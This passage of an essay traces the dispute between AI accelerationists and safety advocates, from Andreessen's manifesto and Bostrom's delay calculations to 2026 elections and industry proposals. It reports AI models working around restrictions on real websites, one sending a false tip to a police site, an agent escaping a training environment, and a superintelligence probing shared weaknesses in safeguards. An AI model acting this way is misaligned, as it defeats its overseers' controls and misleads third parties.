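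By October 2026 there was evidence on this from real websites. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on such sites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, a small version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

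None of these incidents resembles an attempt to kill anyone. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and it was able to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. To that extent people were still in control, as Andreessen said they would be. But the AI looked for ways round its restrictions, which a toaster doesn't do. The incidents are strong evidence against the claim that AI can only ever act as a passive tool, but much weaker evidence of how far a more capable system would go. Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and if he is right, even a modest tendency to get round restrictions could do a lot of damage.

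### The other four fears, and China

The second fear was that AI will ruin society by producing hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen wrote that "AI alignment" had become the term for worries of this kind. He predicted that any rules about what an AI may say would keep expanding, as he believed they had on social media. Whose values an AI should follow is a serious question, but people who fear extinction use "alignment" to mean getting an AI to pursue anybody's goals at all. Someone who wants an AI that will say whatever its owner likes needs to solve that problem too.

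On jobs, Andreessen attacked the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work for people and machines to share. When a machine makes goods cheaper, customers have money left to spend on other things, which creates work for the people who make them. Workers with better tools also produce more, so employers bid up their wages. This argument has held up well over the long run. In his October manifesto, he added the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which shows that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. He took this to guarantee high employment at any level of technology.

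Ricardo's theory suggests that people would always have something to sell, but not that they would get a decent price for it. If an AI can do any job for a dollar an hour, and employers can rent as many copies as they like, no employer will pay a person more than a dollar an hour for work that the AI does equally well. That dollar might buy much more than it does now, because many goods would be cheaper, but land and energy would still be scarce, and the owners of AI would be bidding for both. Most people would then have to live on what they owned or on what a government gave them. Andreessen wrote that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals", but he didn't explain what those without property should live on instead.

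On inequality, Andreessen argued that greedy companies want the largest possible market, so they cut prices until everyone can afford the product, as happened with cars and mobile phones. He cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Low prices help customers, but they help less if those customers have lost their wages.

The only fear Andreessen shared was that AI will help bad people do bad things. He thought existing laws cover these crimes, and that police, armies and security experts should use AI for defence. But laws work best on people who fear prison, and some terrorists don't. Using AI for defence is a good idea, and few people in AI safety would object.

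Andreessen ended with what he called perhaps the scariest risk, that China would dominate AI and export its methods of controlling people. He proposed the strategy Ronald Reagan had used against the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose." He said American companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. Patel agreed that a Chinese lead would be bad, but he thought much of the harm would come from China's probable neglect of alignment. In that case, an American victory helps only if the Americans don't neglect alignment too. One of Patel's readers replied that China has more reason than most countries to solve alignment, because its government insists on AI that enforces its politics.

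The plan also conflicts with Andreessen's argument elsewhere in the essay that nobody can ban AI, because it is only "math and code" and will soon be everywhere, like air. If he is right, the United States will struggle to keep it from China, especially if American companies publish their models for anyone to download.

### The manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) widened the argument from AI to technology in general. He wrote that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argued that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so long-run growth has to come from technology. In his view, free markets direct the process because prices carry knowledge that no planner has. New technology lowers prices, people spend what they save on new things,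 and entrepreneurs invent more technology to meet that demand. Following Land, he called this loop the techno-capital machine. He hoped it would eventually support 50 billion people or more, each with a thousand times the energy that people in rich countries use today.

Andreessen denied that his manifesto was political or utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both denials in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. It is hard to disagree with him, because Andreessen names socialism and "statism" as enemies in the manifesto.

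Andreessen listed Verdon among his "patron saints", but the two differed about the purpose of the techno-capital machine. Verdon had declared no particular allegiance to biological life, while Andreessen wrote that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it "works for us". Andreessen therefore avoids the hardest problem in Verdon's argument, because he never asks anyone to care about entropy. But he needs a reason to expect the machine to keep working for us. It has done so until now largely because companies depend on people as workers and customers, and governments depend on them as taxpayers and soldiers. That dependence would weaken if AI did most of the work and the fighting. Andreessen's only answer is that humans always have been the masters of technology and always will be.

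He also listed his enemies, which he said were bad ideas rather than bad people. He believed a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology had run for six decades, under names that included "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He was angriest about the Precautionary Principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence it is safe. He blamed it for stopping the spread of nuclear power, and he considered that perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

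Nuclear power is a good example for Andreessen's case. Smoke from coal has killed far more people than reactor accidents have, so caution about reactors probably led to many deaths. Max More had made a similar complaint in 2004. But we know coal is deadlier because researchers estimated and compared the deaths from each energy source, which is risk management. The comparison favours nuclear power partly because even the worst reactor accident leaves nearly everyone alive to learn from it.

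Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that Andreessen and his opponents both thought AI would determine the fate of civilisation. Other critics, many of them academics, rejected both sides, dismissing this belief as "AI hype" and calling for more attention to bias, misinformation and economic disruption. Those harms are real, but after three years of rapid progress the charge of hype is much harder to defend.

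### How many lives a delay would cost

In the manifesto's harshest accusation, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". In 2000, Yudkowsky had used the daily death toll as an argument for haste, though he didn't accuse anyone of murder.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose that a sufficiently advanced AI would put an end to all these deaths, but that there is a probability *x* that it would kill everyone instead. Waiting a year costs 0.73% of the people now alive and lowers the risk by some amount *c*. More of them survive if we wait, provided that

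(1 − 0.0073) × (1 − *x* + *c*) > 1 − *x*, that is, *c* > 0.0074 × (1 − *x*).

If the risk is 10%, a one-year delay has to reduce it by about 0.7 percentage points to save lives on average. Launching at once would leave an average of 7.38 billion people alive. Waiting a year would leave about 27 million more alive if the risk fell to 9%, but about 13 million fewer if it fell only to 9.5%.

Andreessen is right that a delay which makes nothing safer could cause a great many deaths. His mistake is to count the people who would die because AI came too late and leave out those who would die because it came too early. "Murder" is also the wrong word for a decision that accepts one risk of death to reduce another. Patients die while regulators wait for the results of drug trials, and we don't normally call the regulators murderers.

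The calculation rests on many assumptions, most of which favour Andreessen. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, cutting the risk by 0.07 percentage points would justify a year's delay. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although most people who die in a given year are old and, without a cure for ageing, would gain only a few years from being saved. It ignores everyone not yet born, and counting them would reduce the required cut almost to nothing, as in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". It favours delay, however, by assuming that nobody more reckless launches in the meantime and that waiting creates no new dangers. The benefit also depends on how people use the year, because time alone doesn't make AI safer.

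### Bostrom's version

Bostrom filled in many of these details in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but will eventually die without it. His finding that people now alive might accept a 97% risk assumes that success would give them 1,400 years of life. If it gave them 60 more years instead of the 40 they can already expect, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and when Bostrom accounts for this reluctance, the best delays get longer.

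His numbers favour haste in one respect. He turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%, which is more than three times the actual death rate. (The actual rate is lower because most people die late in life.) Say that the risk from AI starts at 50% and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk is left. If we count only how many people survive, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

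(1 − *m*) × (1 − 0.9*x*) > 1 − *x*,

where *m* is the yearly death rate. With Bostrom's rate, it pays to wait until the risk falls to about 20%, which takes nine years. With the actual rate, it pays to wait until about 7%, which takes nineteen. The best answer is somewhere between the two, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

Bostrom also modelled development in stages, and often found it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He assumes that researchers will learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study, with rapid progress in the first weeks or months. The best pause then usually lasts from a few months to a few years, depending on the test results. Such a pause would require a developer to hold back a finished, immensely valuable system while competitors caught up. Andreessen's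 policy doesn't allow for that, because he wants every company to move as fast as it can. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that a risk of a few percent could surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but warned that it would be rational for selfish actors to take even bigger risks.

Bostrom also lists many dangers of pausing. For example, work might move into secret or military projects, or a government might build a dangerously powerful apparatus to enforce the pause. He doesn't think his models justify any particular policy, and when he introduced the paper online, he stressed that it leaves out other important factors. This did not satisfy Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. He called accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances, although by Bostrom's reasoning older people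 have more to gain from haste than the young.

How many people would die because of a delay also depends on how quickly AI improves medicine and public safety. Andreessen predicted that AI would speed up science, and it has. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This conjecture about the limits of efficient computation had been open since the late 1970s. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and an extra day's warning can save lives. But while mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they have checked it, a new drug needs years of clinical trials, which is why Bostrom doubts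 that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly.

Andreessen now makes a similar point. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because the world is messy and has 8 billion people in it. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he still expected enormous benefits and blamed regulation, policy and poor infrastructure for many of the obstacles. If society does absorb AI this slowly, having a more powerful model a year earlier would save far fewer than 60 million lives, and pausing to make it safer would lose correspondingly fewer.

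## Is it the same dispute, and where do the camps stand now?

Andreessen ended his manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos, Nick Land and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the Singularity famous. Kurzweil links Andreessen to the older futurists, but the list also includes Adam Smith and Andy Warhol, so it is better evidence of whom Andreessen admires than of where his argument came from. He could have found most of what he wrote about markets in Hayek without ever hearing of the Extropians.

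Verdon and bayeslord acknowledge even less influence from the older dispute. They take their physics from Jeremy England and their account of capitalism from Nick Land, who developed it in the 1990s as a philosophy lecturer at the University of Warwick, away from the Extropians' email list. They also contrast e/acc with transhumanism, saying that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology. The contrast is odd because many Extropians hoped to move their own minds into computers. The real difference is that transhumanists usually wanted to survive the transition themselves.

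The safety side clearly descends from the older dispute. Yudkowsky's institute still exists, and he and its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### One family?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks the two sides are much more closely related than they admit. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (a near-synonym of Extropianism), rationalism (the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. In late 2023, Torres added e/acc to the group, arguing that accelerationists and doomers want much the same future in space but disagree about the risks of getting there.

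Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, applied the idea to the safety side. In this account, the early TESCREALists wanted powerful technologies to create a "cosmic posthuman utopia", then realised that the same technologies could kill everyone. A ban would have meant giving up the utopia, so they tried to make the technologies safe instead. Torres concludes that an "aligned" AI, in the field's traditional sense, is one that brings about the utopia.

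The history is largely right. Yudkowsky rejected Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies, and Bostrom counted a permanent failure to develop as an existential catastrophe. But the conclusion about alignment doesn't follow. A field needn't keep the aims of the one it grew from. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, for example, but chemists aren't trying to make gold. And a parent who only wants her children to grow up has reason to stop an AI from killing them, whatever she thinks of posthumans.

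The best-known reply to Torres is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders easily miss: human minds aren't unique, the future will get very strange very quickly, AI will do much to determine it, and humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as the belief that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

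The label is also a poor guide to what people want done. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause, while Andreessen considers delay deadly. So Torres agrees with one supposed TESCREAList against another on the most practical question in the dispute. The similarities between the two sides help explain why they can argue at all, and why both appeal to future generations. As Prospect observed, the accelerationists think we owe it to those generations to hurry.

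### What has changed

| | 1990s and 2000s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nearly everyone wanted a Singularity | Accelerationists want growth and abundance; some safety advocates want superintelligence once it is safe, others want nobody to build it |
| Cost of delay | Deaths from ageing, a nanotechnology war, a careless rival finishing first | Deaths that AI might prevent, lost growth, a Chinese lead |
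| Human replacement | Yudkowsky accepted it in 1998; de Garis's Cosmists would risk it | Verdon is open to it; Andreessen expects machines to keep serving people |
| What the cautious want | Solve Friendliness before building | Tests, laws, agreed limits or an international halt |
| Who holds power | Small groups with little money | Large companies, investors and governments |
| Evidence | Thought experiments and analogies | The behaviour of working AI systems, though not yet of a superintelligence |

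The argument from deaths has changed least. Yudkowsky made it about his grandparents, Goertzel about his grandmother, and Andreessen about everyone.

Beliefs about the danger have changed much more. In the early dispute, the advocates of haste mostly accepted that a superintelligence might kill everybody. Yudkowsky said so in 1998 and wanted to go ahead anyway, and even Goertzel, who thought the fear exaggerated, was willing to pause if experiments with early machines went badly. Andreessen calls the idea that AI might kill everybody a category error. People who accept the danger can argue about how much caution is needed, but someone who rejects it will see any precaution as a waste and may start to suspect the motives of those who propose it.

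The cautious side has moved just as far in the other direction. Friendly AI was a plan for building a superintelligence, but now the camp wants a halt. Part of the reason is technical. Yudkowsky had imagined programmers designing a mind's goals, whereas companies now train systems whose workings nobody fully understands. Soares's camp thinks the machine-learning revolution has made alignment harder to figure out (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The other reason is strategic, since a halt that bound everyone, if anybody could enforce it, would answer Shane Legg's objection that careful builders will lose to less careful ones.

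Finally, the Extropians' hostility to regulation was mostly theoretical, because hardly anyone in government had heard of seed AI. Governments now have AI laws to pass or repeal, and companies stand to gain or lose fortunes from them. So people can take sides because they dislike licensing rules or distrust Silicon Valley, without having any opinion about the Singularity.

### The Extropians meet again

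In January 2026, Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky, all veterans of the Extropians list, met online to argue about AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) described the discussion as a revival festival, with the same people debating the same issues. The reviewer belongs to what he calls the "hardline pro-AI camp", so his account is not neutral, but it shows where the old allies now disagree.

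More emphasised the risk of *not* using AGI, saying that everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI could help. Yudkowsky answered that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone dies. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because nobody can inspect the inner workings of a large language model well enough to know why it does what it does. Although he had been ready in 1999 to evade any regulation of AI, he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count it a success if humanity survived, even if there was a conventional war.

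Other participants preferred the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards cover each other's holes. If each of four safeguards fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all four will fail together only once in 10,000 times. But if they always fail together, the risk is still one in ten. Engineers guarding against accidents can often keep the failures fairly independent, but a superintelligence that wanted to get past the safeguards would look for weaknesses they share, which is why Yudkowsky puts so little trust in layering them.

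The participants also discussed "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the half-joking rule that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the threshold began at 160, it would fall to 150 after fifteen years, and on the usual bell curve about fourteen times as many people would meet it. Some thought the remedy was to build a "technological immune system" of vaccines and other defences, or to improve human brains so that people could keep up with AI. Yudkowsky was sceptical about improving brains.

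Vita-More remarked that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." The reviewer took this as a reason to accept some misalignment between people and AI as well. But Vita-More and Yudkowsky are about equally powerful and neither can destroy the other, while a misaligned AI might be powerful enough to destroy people.

### Between the camps

The "immune system" idea is close to the position that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took in "My techno-optimism", his November 2023 response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he thought it matters which technologies come first. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted people to speed up inventions that make it easier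 to protect something than to attack it, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. His historical model was Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free without a powerful central ruler.

This avoids a weakness in Verdon's argument for variety, because a world with better defences can survive more failed experiments. It also gives the libertarians a way to act on risk instead of denying it. But many AI abilities help both attackers and defenders. A company can use a system that finds software flaws to repair them, and a thief can use it to exploit them before they are fixed. A superintelligence could also choose an attack that existing defences, such as air filters, don't cover.

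Buterin addressed this problem in a January 2025 update. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that wasn't enough, preparing a "soft pause" on the largest computers. Their chips would need new signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running. To prevent anyone from using the pause only against their rivals, the design would make it impractical to switch off one country's machines alone. In an emergency, the world could cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. So even the friendliest critic of accelerationism came to want a way to slow AI down.

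AI companies that warn of catastrophe while building the technology are harder to place in a camp. They usually argue that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be someone careful. Yudkowsky gave almost the same reason for starting an AI project in 2001. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are a real sacrifice in a race this fast, but they are very short compared with the years of preparation that Yudkowsky once thought necessary.

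### Votes and money

Accelerationists got much of what they wanted from the 2024 US election. Andreessen supported Donald Trump, who revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But in July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a Republican plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

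The industry responded to reluctant lawmakers with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave it $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

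Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures. Sledge's total for both is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest amount was $4.8 million, which two groups linked to Leading the Future spent in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats, and Leading the Future finished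 with just over $20 million. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money that crypto and AI groups put into competitive races went to losers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The election results partly reflect a bad year for Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that most Republicans funded by either AI network lost in the closest races. The votes on data centres are better evidence of public feeling about AI because they didn't involve a candidate's party, and voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people may vote against a data centre because they worry about their electricity bill or their job. The safety side has gained millions of allies who dislike AI, and it can't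 assume that they share its reasons.

### Strange allies

By September 2026, news organisations were publishing guides to the factions. *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026), written by the news agency AFP, sorted people into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. It put Amodei with the doomers, beside Hinton and Yudkowsky, although his company builds some of the most powerful AI in the world. Among the accelerationists it counted Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) rejected the picture of two opposing sides. Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and Steve Bannon, the nationalist former adviser to Trump, don't fit sensibly on a single line from "fast" to "slow", and both appeared in its illustration with Amodei, Sacks and Hinton.

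Two months later, an even odder group joined in criticising Anthropic. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control or give a few people too much power. Soares signed, as did the leaders of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop frontier development. Verdon also signed, along with Connor Leahy, who had debated him for three hours in 2024, and Torres, who thinks most of these people belong to the same dangerous family. Within a week the statement had more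 than 1,000 signatures.

The wording made this possible, because the sentence about self-improving AI covers both Verdon's fear of concentrated power and Soares's fear of AI that escapes control. The signers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which is Andreessen's complaint about bootleggers. Yet *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety's own charges include lobbying to *weaken* safety bills and dropping a promise to pause unilaterally. Safety advocates can therefore sign because they think Anthropic wants too little regulation, and accelerationists because they think it wants too much. Soares and Verdon would still disagree if Anthropic closed, because Soares would want its rivals to close too and Verdon would want more of them.

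The charge of hypocrisy has some force, since a company that sells itself as the safe choice invites scrutiny. But it doesn't answer Anthropic's main argument, that stopping alone would leave frontier AI development to others. The organisers write that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing. An agreement among the companies would address that argument, and OpenAI proposed one twelve days after the statement came out.

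The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, according to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). Altman and Brockman now write, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that keeping people in control is "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the plan, as summarised in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on a series of limits and show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared because its own pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, had come "at a real competitive cost".

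Altman and Brockman want to measure capability by perplexity, which is a score for predicting text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. This rule is appealingly simple and oddly close to Verdon's wish for only a few bits of control from the top. But two labs could start from models with the same perplexity, and one could make its model far more capable by training it to use tools and work on a problem for days.

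Brockman's name on the proposal is surprising, given how much he had spent to elect opponents of strict AI laws. The two positions are compatible if he wants companies, rather than governments, to set the limits. However, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Vinge's old objection to bans applies fully to an agreement without inspectors or penalties.
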